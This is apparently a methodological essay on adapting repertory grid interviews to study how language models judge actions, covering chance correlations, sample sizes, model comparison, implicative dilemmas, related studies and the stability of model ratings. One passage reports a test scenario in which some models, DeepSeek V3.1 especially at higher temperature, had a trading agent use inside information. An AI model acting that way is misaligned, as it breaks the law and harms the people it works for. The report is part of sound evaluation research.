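Random ratings also produce correlations and components, so the researcher needs to know how large these would be by chance. Standard tables give this for a single correlation. With six actions, a correlation must reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so even the 0.79 in the example falls short. With 30 actions, 0.36 is enough.

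There is no such table for the size of the first component. In 1977 Slater instead looked at the statistics of grids filled with random ratings. Bell (2004), in *When is my grid cognitively complex and when is it simple?*, extended the idea to 834 real grids from a variety of studies. He shuffled the ratings in each grid 100 times, which kept the numbers but destroyed any pattern, and compared the original with its shuffled versions. In 88 per cent of the grids, the first component was larger than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffled versions.

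Bell then tested each later component against its random counterpart, a method called parallel analysis. About 12 per cent of the grids had no component that exceeded chance, 70 per cent had one, 18 per cent had two, and a single grid had three. He found this "somewhat disappointing", because the grids averaged 11 constructs and could have held three or four independent dimensions. A second method, which stops extracting components once the remaining correlations are as small as possible, found two or more in about half the grids. The two methods agreed on the number of components in only 54 per cent of cases.

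Bell's results are a reason for caution in listing a model's dimensions of judgement. Even people's grids, which usually contain about a dozen differently worded constructs, often have only one or two dimensions that clearly exceed chance, and the count depends on the test. Some tests are far too lenient. Yorke used the one built into INGRID on one of his grids and got nine significant components, the ninth of which accounted for 0.52 per cent of the variance.

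When two rows of six ratings are randomly shuffled, their squared correlation averages 0.20. In the invented grid, the squared correlations among honest, kind and respectful average 0.15, so these three constructs are, if anything, less closely related than randomly shuffled rows. The first component explains 55 per cent of the variance, but this is not evidence of a general dimension.

Some grid users have objected to any use of principal component analysis because grids have so few elements. Riemann, in *Re: Grid analysis*, a mailing list post, replied that this misunderstands its purpose, which is to show the relations within a particular grid. He is right if the researcher only wants to summarise six ratings on each construct. But the purpose of interviewing a model is to learn how it judges actions in general, and the six actions are only a very small sample of those.

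### How many actions are enough?

Ray Cooksey recommends 5 to 10 cases for each feature that might influence the judge, a common rule of thumb in research on judgement. By this rule, three constructs need 15 to 30 actions and twelve need 60 to 120. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, which cites the rule, gave nurses 25 cases with five features each. Its sample was still too small to analyse all five features, partly because they were closely correlated and partly because five of the cases were repeats.

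Both problems could arise with a model. Ratings of honesty, kindness and respect will often rise together, so the actions should include some that separate them, such as an honest insult or a respectful lie. A hundred rewordings of the same six replies would show how steady the ratings are, but they would count for little more than six actions because the model would not be judging anything new.

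Rating 100 actions on twelve constructs would take only 1,200 prompts, plus 100 for the overall ratings. Using every triad to elicit constructs would take far more, because even 60 actions form 34,220 triads. It would make sense to elicit the constructs from about a dozen actions, which form 220 triads, and then have the model rate a much larger set. The researcher should leave part of that set out of the regression and use it to test whether the constructs predict the overall ratings.

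### Comparing two models

The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology advises keeping either the elements or the constructs constant when comparing grids. Keeping the elements constant is better for comparing models, because models may interpret the words of a supplied construct differently.

If two models have rated the same actions, each on its own constructs, the researcher can correlate every construct in one grid with every construct in the other to find the closest matches. Suppose one model's honest–flattering closely follows another's useful–useless across 100 varied actions. The models are then sorting the actions in much the same way, whatever words they use. With few actions, close matches are almost inevitable. If a construct from one model is compared with twelve unrelated constructs from the other across only six actions, at least one will correlate with it at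 0.6 or more, positively or negatively, over nine times in ten. The researcher should therefore shuffle one of the grids to see how close the best matches are by chance.

Another method compares the distances between actions instead of the constructs. The distance between two actions is the square root of the sum of their squared rating differences. INGRID rescales these distances so that they average about 1 and seldom exceed 2, according to Shek (2012), in *Evaluation of a Positive Youth Development Program*. In the invented grid, gentle criticism and asking first are 0.25 apart, and false praise and blunt criticism are 1.30 apart. Six actions have 15 distances, and if a second model's 15 were very different, that model would be grouping the actions differently. Duplicate constructs can distort this comparison too, since five versions of honest–flattering would make honesty count five times.

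Correlations also ignore the level of the ratings. Yorke gives the example of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, which correlate perfectly although every number in the second set is three points higher. Two models could rank the six replies in the same order while one rated false praise as acceptable and the other rated it as terrible. The comparison should therefore include the averages and the individual ratings. Any difference between two models should also be larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

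Pooling the grids of many models into one large table is often unhelpful. Yorke describes a study in which 60 people compared 25 holiday resorts and produced 672 constructs between them. The first six components accounted for only 52 per cent of the variance, and the researchers struggled to interpret them. Averaging the ratings can instead hide differences between individuals. Yorke argues that this happened in a study of teacher training, where the researchers averaged everyone's ratings on the same supplied constructs and two components then accounted for 88 per cent of the variance. The elements also differed, because each teacher had been thinking of different colleagues.

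### Implicative dilemmas

Clinicians also use grids to look for conflicts within one person's constructs. In an implicative dilemma, a change the person wants on one construct seems to bring an unwanted change on another. *Depression and Identity* (Montesano, Feixas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a depressed person who would like to be happy but associates happy people with being bad. Because this person is already good and wants to remain so, they may resist getting better.

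Finding a dilemma requires two extra elements, usually "self now" and "ideal self". A construct is congruent if the two have nearly the same rating and discrepant if their ratings are far apart. On a five-point scale, *Implicative Dilemmas*, the documentation for OpenRepGrid's dilemma test, sets the limits at a difference of at most 1 for congruent and at least 3 for discrepant. A dilemma exists if the desired pole of a discrepant construct correlates with the undesired pole of a congruent one at 0.35 or higher.

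Montesano and colleagues reanalysed the grids of 161 people with major depression and 110 without. In the original analysis, 68.3 per cent of the patients had at least one dilemma, compared with roughly a third of non-clinical participants. The reanalysis linked dilemmas to the severity of symptoms and how well people functioned, but the gap between the actual and ideal selves predicted who was depressed better than dilemmas did.

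Suppose a model rated its usual reply to novelists as 5 for honest and 1 for kind, and its ideal reply as 5 and 4. Honest would be congruent and kind discrepant. The model would have a dilemma if kind replies tended to be flattering, but it has none because the correlation across the six actions is −0.03. If the researcher had left out C and F, the correlation would be −0.94 and the model would seem to have a severe dilemma. A person who knows nobody both happy and good may really find it hard to imagine being both, but in the model's grid the researcher would have created the conflict by choosing the actions. The threshold of 0.35 is also low for a small grid, since two unrelated constructs with six ratings each will reach it in the required direction about one time in four.

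It is less clear what "self now" would mean for a model. Yorke notes that even a person has past, present and possible selves, and asks which of them the element "self" refers to. A model might describe its default persona, a persona from the user's instructions, or AI systems in general. It would be better to have the model rate its own behaviour. The researcher could collect 20 replies that the model wrote to novelists and have it rate them in fresh contexts, without telling it who wrote them. The average rating would stand in for "self now". A gap between those ratings and the model's ratings of "myself" would also be a finding.

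Behaviour can also stand in for a past self. After a three-year youth programme, Shek asked 104 students in Hong Kong to rate themselves as they had been before it and as they were after it. Their average distance from their ideal selves was 1.32 for the earlier self and 0.88 for the later one. The first figure depends on the students' memory and perhaps on a wish to have improved. A developer that has kept an earlier version of a model can give both versions the same prompts and compare their replies.

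"Ideal self" is harder to replace. It could mean the reply the model would rate highest, the reply it thinks its developer wants, or the reply it expects a user to like, so the prompt would have to specify which. A middle rating for the ideal is also ambiguous. Suarez and Feixas (2020), in *Cognitive Conflict in Borderline Personality Disorder*, treat it as a sign of a "dilemmatic construct", where a person can't settle on either pole. But a model that rated its ideal reply halfway between short and long might just consider a medium length sensible.

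Even with these elements defined, only part of the clinical idea would apply to a model. A patient's dilemma matters because it may stop the patient from changing, whereas developers decide how to retrain a model. A researcher could still learn which improvements the model's ratings associate with which losses. If kindness ratings rose with flattery ratings across 100 varied replies, a developer who trained the model to be kinder would have reason to check whether it had also become less honest.

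## What have comparison tasks already shown about models?

Searches of research preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no study that gives a language model a full repertory grid, though one may exist in journals the searches missed. Studies of single steps of the method mostly compare objects, words or models' answers.

Many studies combine grids and computers, but the respondent is a person. Studies of speech interfaces, for example, have asked users how a voice assistant differs from a human conversation partner. The study of human control in military systems was also about how people see machines. Designers have long used grids this way, with elements ranging from usage scenarios to prototypes, according to *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009). A computer can also run the interview or analyse the ratings, as PEGASUS did for Arthur. A language model could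 probably do that job better, but the constructs would still be Arthur's. To learn how a model judges, the researcher has to get both the constructs and the ratings from the model.

### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, the respondent sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. The task resembles Kelly's triad question, except that the respondent doesn't have to name a reason. *VICE* (2022), which presents a way of analysing such picks, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has paired the suit with the car, perhaps because both are man-made, but a single pick can't confirm that reason.

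Many picks together can show which likenesses guide the choices, because the third item changes which likeness matters. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, since both are food. If the third item is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

To find the dimensions behind the picks, the researcher gives every item a weight of zero or more on each of a large number of unnamed dimensions. The similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their weights, written xᵢ·xⱼ. The probability that the respondent pairs items i and j, leaving out k, is then:

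P = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose three of the replies to the novelist are weighted on two invented dimensions, "names faults" and "spares feelings". False praise (A) has weights of 0 and 1, blunt criticism (B) 2 and 0, and gentle criticism (C) 1 and 1. The similarities are 0 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. The formula gives a 67 per cent chance that A is the odd one out, a 24 per cent chance that B is, and a 9 per cent chance that C is.

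In practice the weights are unknown, so a computer starts with random ones and adjusts them until the formula gives high probabilities to the picks the respondent made. A penalty on the total weight pushes most weights to zero, so each item ends up with weight on only a few dimensions. Someone then names each dimension by looking at the items with the highest weights on it.

The result has only one pole, so it is not quite a construct in Kelly's sense. False praise and a refusal to comment would both score zero on "names faults", although one flatters the writer and the other evades the question. A grid would also elicit the contrasting pole, which could separate the two responses.

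### Dimensions fitted to models' picks

The largest collection of such picks uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Together, 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, or less than half a per cent. Their picks yielded 66 dimensions. The list in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes food-related, animal-related, red, long or thin, and valuable or precious.

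Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same triplets to two models that are now very old. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's picks and tested them on picks they had held back:

| | Correct predictions | Best possible |
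|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

The best possible score is below 100 per cent because people and models don't always make the same pick twice. Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reached 87 per cent of that limit for ChatGPT-3.5, but guessing alone would reach 51 per cent. With guessing subtracted from both the score and the limit, the dimensions captured about 74 per cent of what was predictable for each model and 91 per cent for people. That is still a good result for a method that uses no words from the respondent.

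Most of the dimensions were easy to name, including 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66. Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated at more than 0.4 with a human dimension. ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape, as expected of a text-only model, but it made some finer distinctions than people did, such as between wild animals and livestock. So the method can find dimensions on which a model and people differ.

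To see which dimensions mattered in a particular pick, the researchers deleted each one from their formula in turn and measured how much the predicted probability changed. People sometimes seemed to choose by redness where ChatGPT-3.5 seemed to choose by whether a thing was protective. In repertory grid terms, this makes "protective" a predictive construct. The test can't establish that it is a used construct, because deleting a dimension changes only the researchers' formula, not the model.

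Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, using 128 of the THINGS objects. They asked each model which of two objects was more similar to a third, the anchor. To estimate how many answers they needed, they multiplied the number of objects, the number of dimensions and the base-2 logarithm of the number of objects. For 30 dimensions this gives about 26,900, and they collected 35,000 answers from each model. By the same rule, 100 actions that vary on five dimensions would need only about 3,300.

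Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like result. It was still a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the work with 213 emotion words, which are closer to questions of good and bad. Post-training may therefore change how a model groups things as well as how it talks about them. But the comparison is correlational, and models without instruction tuning may also be worse at answering the question.

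A human-like result also doesn't require an advanced model. FastText, a much smaller and older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers learned from text, matched people notably well. GPT-5.4 matched them less closely than some open models with much lower scores on general tests.

### Do a model's answers match its activations?

A model's picks could differ from the similarities in its activations. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) examined both in 32 small and medium-sized models. They used 2,539 word triplets, each with an anchor and two options. For each triplet, at least 17 people had said which option was closer in meaning to the anchor.

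The researchers recorded each model's activations for the three words separately. They counted the option whose activations pointed in the more similar direction to the anchor's as the model's internal choice. A network computes its activations in a series of layers, and they report the layer that agreed best with the human majority. They also put the question to the instruction-tuned models in words. These are some of the results, as shares of triplets on which the model agreed with the majority:

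| Model | Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | Best layer | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 82% | 83% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The small models had human-like similarities in their activations but answered no better than chance. The OpenELM models almost never answered in the required form, although their best layers scored 77 to 81 per cent. A poor grid from a small model might therefore reflect its ability to answer more than how it represents the actions. Today's leading models no longer have this difficulty.

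Instruction tuning also raised the internal scores in some families, for instance from 66 to 80 per cent in the smallest Qwen model, but it made little difference in the Llama models. Because the internal scores come from activations and don't require the model to answer anything, the increases support the idea that post-training changes the groupings themselves.

Equal scores for the larger models' answers and activations don't prove that the answers follow the activations. Llama 3.1's answers disagreed with the majority on 18 per cent of the triplets, and so did its best layer. If these were different triplets, the answers and the layer would disagree with each other on 36 per cent. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also slightly inflates the score for the activations.

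Du and colleagues directly compared the picks made by the same size of Llama 3.1 with its activations, using 48 objects. The similarities between objects based on its picks correlated at 0.55 with those based on its last layer. A grid built from a model's answers could therefore miss dimensions that are present in its activations, or contain some that are hard to find there.

The triplet that gives *Cat, Rat, Meow* its title illustrates another problem for a grid of actions. Most people judged "meow" closer to "cat" than "rat" was, but "rat" was closer in the activations of every model without instruction tuning. Both answers are reasonable, because a rat is the same type of thing as a cat and a meow is associated with cats. A model comparing actions could likewise group them by topic or length rather than by which are better. Using several replies to one request, as in the novelist example,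 at least keeps the topic constant.

Even then, a similarity task doesn't collect an overall rating, so it can't show which dimensions are evaluative. Few of the human THINGS dimensions sound evaluative. A researcher could fit dimensions to a model's picks among actions and then check which ones predict its overall ratings. This would usefully complement a grid because it could reveal a dimension that the model uses to sort actions but never mentions.

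### VibeCheck: a model names the differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe how two models' answers to the same prompts differ. GPT-4o reads a sample of the paired answers and proposes two-ended axes, such as formal–friendly, with a description of each end. It then condenses these axes into a shorter list.

Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, judge which answer in each pair is further towards one end of an axis. The system drops axes on which these judges agree too little or which barely separate the two models being compared. It uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer someone preferred. GPT-4o then looks at pairs where the system guessed the wrong author and proposes new axes, usually over three rounds. PEGASUS prompted Arthur in much the same way when his ratings failed to separate two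 activities.

The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. It compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The axes predicted which model wrote an answer with 80 per cent accuracy and which answer users preferred with 61 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A list of ten common axes that GPT-4o wrote in advance reached 72 per cent on the first task and 61 on the second. Finding axes in the answers thus helped to tell the models apart but did not improve predictions of which answer people preferred. A grid study should also include a ready-made list, to check whether the elicited constructs predict the overall ratings any better than the list does.

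In three further tests, models also supplied the preferences. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged summaries, solutions to maths problems and image captions, and the axes predicted their verdicts 61, 73 and 89 per cent of the time respectively. These tests come closest to showing that dimensions named by a model can predict a model's judgements. But for summaries and maths, the axes did worse than always choosing the more popular model would have, because the judges preferred one model's summaries 71 per cent of the time and one model's maths solutions 76 per cent of the time.

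Dunlap and colleagues also compared the system's axes with differences that 200 human annotators had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. The system found most of these differences, including that ChatGPT was more formal and showed less emotion. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and keeps strictly to the question. The researchers suspect a weakness in GPT-4o, which proposed the axes, since these faults are typical of GPT models. A model interviewed with a grid might have similar blind spots, which the interviewer could cover by supplying some constructs.

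VibeCheck elicits axes, merges them and rates items on them. But GPT-4o was asked to describe how two models' answers differed, and other models did the rating. The axes may therefore not be the ones GPT-4o itself would use to judge an answer good or bad.

### Five factors from value words

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions of value across many models. Psychologists have long collected words for traits or values from dictionaries, had people rate themselves or others on them, and looked for groups of words whose ratings vary together. The new method instead collects the words from text that models have written.

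One helper model picked out statements that express a value, and another assigned value words to them. Handing found money to a police officer, for instance, might be labeled "honesty" and "altruism". The researchers gathered 1,183 distinct words and cut them to 123 by dropping the less frequent word of each near-duplicate pair. They then asked 33 models 123 questions, each written to bring out one of the values, under 21 different instructions. A helper model scored how far the answers supported or opposed each value.

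This gave 693 combinations of model and instruction, each with scores on 123 values. Principal component analysis reduced these to five factors:

- social responsibility (such as equity and empathy)
- risk-taking (challenge, boldness)
- rule-following (order, prudence)
- self-competence (confidence, achievement)
- rationality (objectivity, logic)

Risk-taking and rule-following were the most strongly opposed, with a correlation of −0.55.

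The instructions may have produced much of this structure. Only one was neutral ("You are a helpful assistant"). The other 20 told the model what to value, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws. If a model follows its instructions, those two alone will separate risk-taking from rule-following in its answers. The factors may therefore describe the personas that models can adopt better than how any one model judges by default.

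The factors also describe differences between respondents, whereas a grid shows how one respondent rates different actions. If all 693 combinations had supported honesty equally, honesty could not have contributed to any factor, however much it mattered to each model's judgements.

Ye and colleagues tested their five factors against the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, a standard account of human values. In predicting which of two models was safer, the five factors were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 for Schwartz's four broad values and 74 for his ten narrower ones, though the margins of error (9, 15 and 16 points) overlap. The five factors also did better on most measures of statistical fit, but slightly worse on one. On the comparative fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, they scored 0.68, while the two versions of Schwartz's system scored 0.56 and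 0.23. The case for these five factors in particular is therefore fairly weak, but the work shows that researchers can automatically collect, merge and score value words on a large scale.

### The steps nobody has joined

A full grid takes the constructs, the ratings and the overall judgements from the same respondent. The existing methods divide this work up:

| | What the respondent compares | Who names the dimensions | Who places items on them | Who gives an overall judgement |
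|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three objects | The researchers | A formula fitted to the respondent's picks | No one |
| Linhardt and colleagues | Two words with an anchor | No one | No one | No one |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Answers from two models | GPT-4o | Two other models | Users, or GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Ye and colleagues | Nothing; it answers questions | A helper model | Another helper model | No one |
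| A full grid | Three actions | The respondent | The respondent | The respondent |

Existing data might fill part of the gap. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 to pick the odd one out of three objects and explain its choice in detail, but they fitted the dimensions to the picks alone. If the explanations still exist, someone could check whether the stated reasons match the dimensions that best predict the picks. This would compare stated with predictive constructs across millions of triplets, though the items are objects rather than actions and the model is from 2023.

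## Would a model give the same grid twice?

A second interview could match the first in its constructs, its ratings or its structure, meaning the correlations and components from the analysis. Any of these can match without the others. A model might give the construct honest–flattering both times, yet rate the warm but vague reply (E) 2 for honesty in one grid and 4 in the next. Or it might call the construct truthful–sycophantic the second time and rate all six replies the same.

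A grid's structure can stay the same when its ratings change. If every overall rating in the invented grid fell by a point, for example, the correlations would be unaffected, because they don't depend on the average rating. In a small grid, changing just two ratings can also alter the structure considerably. If the kindness rating fell from 4 to 3 for false praise and rose from 1 to 3 for blunt criticism, the correlation between honesty and kindness would rise from −0.03 to 0.47, even with the other 22 ratings unchanged.

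### How stable people's grids are

People repeat many of their constructs. Yorke describes early work by Hunt, whose students repeated about 70 per cent of their constructs when given a different list of people. In 1961 Fjeld and Landfield interviewed students twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of about 0.80 between the two sets of constructs. When the students placed the same acquaintances on the same constructs again, 83 per cent of the placements matched.

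Repeating a grid doesn't show that its list of constructs is complete. Yorke collected 27 grids from 14 science teachers in their first year, when keeping control of a class is a major worry. Only two of the grids contained a construct about discipline. One came from a teacher who could hear a noisy class next door. At the end of the year he completed another grid in a quiet room and gave no construct about discipline, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment.

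Yorke also had the teachers repeat their ratings after about four days. He added up the changes, divided by the largest total change possible and subtracted the result from 1. The median score was 0.75 near the start of the school year and 0.81 at the end. On a five-point scale, ratings picked at random would score about 0.50, so 0.75 is only halfway between chance and perfect repetition.

Most of the studies Yorke reviewed measured structure. Their stability coefficients centred on about 0.60 but varied widely between individuals, from −0.56 to 0.93 in one study. Stability also varied with the elements. It was 0.93 when people ranked common objects on physical attributes and 0.86 when they ranked ten photographs of strangers on personal attributes, but only 0.56 in another study with 15 photographs. Yorke suspected that people rank the extreme cases consistently but change the order of those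 in the middle.

A later study, *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids* (Smith, 2000), found more stability. Smith interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. The pattern of relationships among a teacher's constructs had an average stability of 0.77. The share of variance explained by the first component had a stability of 0.73, but this is a weaker test because the component could explain 55 per cent of the variance each time and still combine different constructs.

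### Kelly's objection

Kelly described people as "a form of motion" and expected their constructs to change. On his view, a low coefficient might mean that the grid is unreliable or that the person has changed, and we can't tell which from the coefficient alone. In one psychotherapy group, patients completed grids about one another five times in a year. Their views of one another changed markedly, but the relationships among their constructs did not change significantly. Reid, another researcher Yorke cites, thought the interview itself was as likely to cause changes as to measure them.

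The objection has much less force for a model. The network stays the same between two conversations, and in a fresh context it has no record of the first interview. If the same version gives two different grids, growth or reconsideration between the interviews can't explain the difference. But developers replace versions, sometimes without saying so. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites substantial shifts in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. A researcher should therefore record the exact version and treat a new one as a changed respondent.

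A model's judgments may reasonably differ between situations. But if its rating of the same reply changes when the prompt says "score" instead of "rate", the difference is error.

### Repeating the same prompt

A model usually picks each piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Even so, answers to an identical prompt often barely vary. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) drew 33 answers per question, some with the options reversed. In 82.7 per cent of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same.

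Temperature matters more when a model is close to choosing either way. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a scenario in which a trading agent could use inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 used it in 5 per cent of trials at temperature 0 and 53 per cent at 0.6, while GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never used it at any temperature. A temperature of 0 gives steadier answers but may hide how close a judgement is. According to Lin, it also doesn't guarantee identical answers, because of small differences in how the provider's computers carry out the arithmetic.

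### Changing the order

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated on language models a classic experiment in which people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. They tested eight models, all now very old, at four temperatures and with three wordings, for 96 settings in all. They looked for an order effect in the same direction as in people that disappeared when the model saw both orders together, and by their count found it in only nine settings. About five of the 96 would show a significant order effect by chance, so this is weak evidence that models share the human tendency.

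Models can have their own order effects. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, a study of arbitrary preferences, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first 82 per cent of the time, while the other four models did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time.

Models' moral judgements can also change with the order of the options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which wrong was worse. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, at six levels of severity. For each model and level, the researchers tried to derive a ranking of the seven from the model's choices. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form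 one, in 26 of 30 cases. The test is strict, since swapping two neighbours counts as a change, but some of the changes were large. In one of Grok's rankings, physical harm dropped from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six severity levels, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call the averaged ranking an artefact, which seems right for the average over severity levels because it mixes different stories. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend because it cancels a tendency to pick the first option. In a grid study, the researcher should analyse each order separately before averaging, to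 see how strong that tendency is. The five models had to answer without reasoning first, and their answers might be more consistent if they were allowed to reason.

### Changing the wording

To test the effect of wording, Blumer and colleagues wrote 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They used each version to compare 200 pairs of names in both orders, making 20,000 comparisons per model. They did the same for numbers and fictional cities. Wording accounted for 1 to 20 per cent of the variance in the results, depending on the model and the subject.

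Some wordings also gave more consistent answers than others. In a separate analysis, the researchers calculated what share of comparisons they would have to reverse to get a perfectly consistent ranking. For numbers, it was a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and 0.2 per cent with "which one would you put first?" The second wording gave such consistent answers because the model sorted the numbers. A researcher who chose the most repeatable wording for a grid might likewise get answers to a different question from the one they meant to ask.

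Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the options changed 14.3 per cent of its verdicts on ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But the model still sided with whichever party narrated a conflict about as often as before, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

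Studies of how models respond to reworded moral questions seem to disagree. Libert and colleagues put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, such as responding to a chemical leak or deciding whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They worded each scenario in five ways, keeping the numbers and the morally relevant facts the same, and ran each version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, the rate of choosing a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between wordings in at least one case. The largest difference was 99 points, while chance would typically move a rate by at most 5. But *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs.

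The two studies differ in what they could detect. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with two defensible answers and reported the largest differences. The other study had only ten pairs and compared verdicts, so a model that leaned 60 per cent towards an answer in one wording and 95 per cent in another would usually have given matching verdicts. Models' verdicts are probably stable in clear cases but not in close ones. If the same is true of grids, false praise would keep its low honesty rating under any wording, but replies near the middle of the scale would move, much as the photographs did in Yorke's explanation.

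### Changing the language

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral questions in six languages. For one set of questions, it compared the models' verdicts with those of people who spoke each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of this gap may reflect the models' weaker Hindi rather than different values.

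The reasons varied less. When another model classified the explanations given by Qwen 3.5 27B, the best performer, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appealing to duty was. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a similar result within one language. Adding irrelevant but emotional text to everyday dilemmas shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 per cent on average, but the values the models mentioned did not vary significantly.

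A model might therefore name the construct harmful–harmless in every language and under every wording, even as its ratings and overall judgements changed. Researchers who checked only whether the same constructs reappeared would overestimate how stable the grid is.

### What counts as one respondent

A thousand grids from one model are repeated observations of a single respondent. Lin compares repeated prompts to having one person read 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations of that person. Treating these observations as independent participants is called pseudoreplication, and it makes chance results look significant. More runs describe that model more precisely but give no information about models in general. When a study tests fewer than five models, Lin recommends describing only those models.

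*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that a new run may add little. Models played patients and answered a standard questionnaire 50 times in separate conversations. For 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 scores were identical, which would hardly ever happen with 50 real patients.

Changing the persona affects a model's answers much more than repeating a run does. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports average questionnaire scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 for personas of low, moderate and high intensity. Differences between conversations under the same conditions accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variance, so in this respect a persona is more like a separate respondent than a run is.

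A grid collected without special instructions measures the constructs of the default persona, the helpful assistant. The same model might give a very different grid if told to play a ruthless publisher, but that wouldn't make the assistant's grid unreliable. It therefore makes sense to define the respondent as a specific version of a model with a specific persona and settings. The default persona is the natural place to start because so many people use it. But companies often add instructions, so a finding about the default may not hold for a shop's customer service agent.

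### A plan for testing stability

The researcher should first fix the model version, persona, language and temperature, then vary details that should not affect the grid. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing models' personalities, varies the instruction, the wording of the questions and options, and the order of the options, as well as temperature. For a grid, the researcher should also vary the order of the actions in a triad and which pole comes first.

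Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to divide the effort between wordings and runs. The method, generalizability theory, splits the variance in ratings by source. Applied to one model's ratings on one construct, it gives this coefficient:

G = A / (A + W/w + E/(w × r))

A is the variance due to real differences between actions, W is the variance due to different wordings putting the actions in a different order, and E is the variance between runs. The researcher averages over w wordings with r runs each. G is 1 if the ratings would put the actions in the same order, with the same spacing, under any acceptable wording.

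Kishore's simulated data, limited to a single model, give roughly A = 1.24, W = 0.12 and E = 0.11. With these values, running one wording once gives a G of 0.84. Running it five times raises G to 0.90, while running five wordings once each raises it to 0.96, because repeating one prompt can't reduce W. A high G doesn't rule out a constant bias. In Kishore's example, every model and wording favoured longer answers, which made the scores look more reliable.

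Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, and two experts should first check that they are equivalent. With six wordings, both pole orders and three runs, each rating takes 36 prompts. Rating thirty actions on twelve constructs, plus one overall rating per action, makes 390 ratings and 14,040 prompts. The researcher should also elicit the constructs again under each wording and merge duplicates separately each time, so that no list can influence another.

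These would be reasonable limits to set before collecting the data:

| | Statistic | Result in people | Unstable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructs | Share that recur under another wording | About 70% (Hunt) | Below 70% |
| Ratings | G for one wording and one run | No direct equivalent | Below 0.80 |
| Structure | Correlation between the 66 construct correlations under two wordings | 0.77 over a year (Smith) | Below 0.77 |

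The human figures are a low standard for the model because Smith's teachers, unlike the model, had a year in which to change their minds. The researcher should also check each construct's correlation with the overall rating. If swapping the poles or rewording the question turns a clearly positive correlation into a clearly negative one, that construct is unstable even if the grid as a whole passes.

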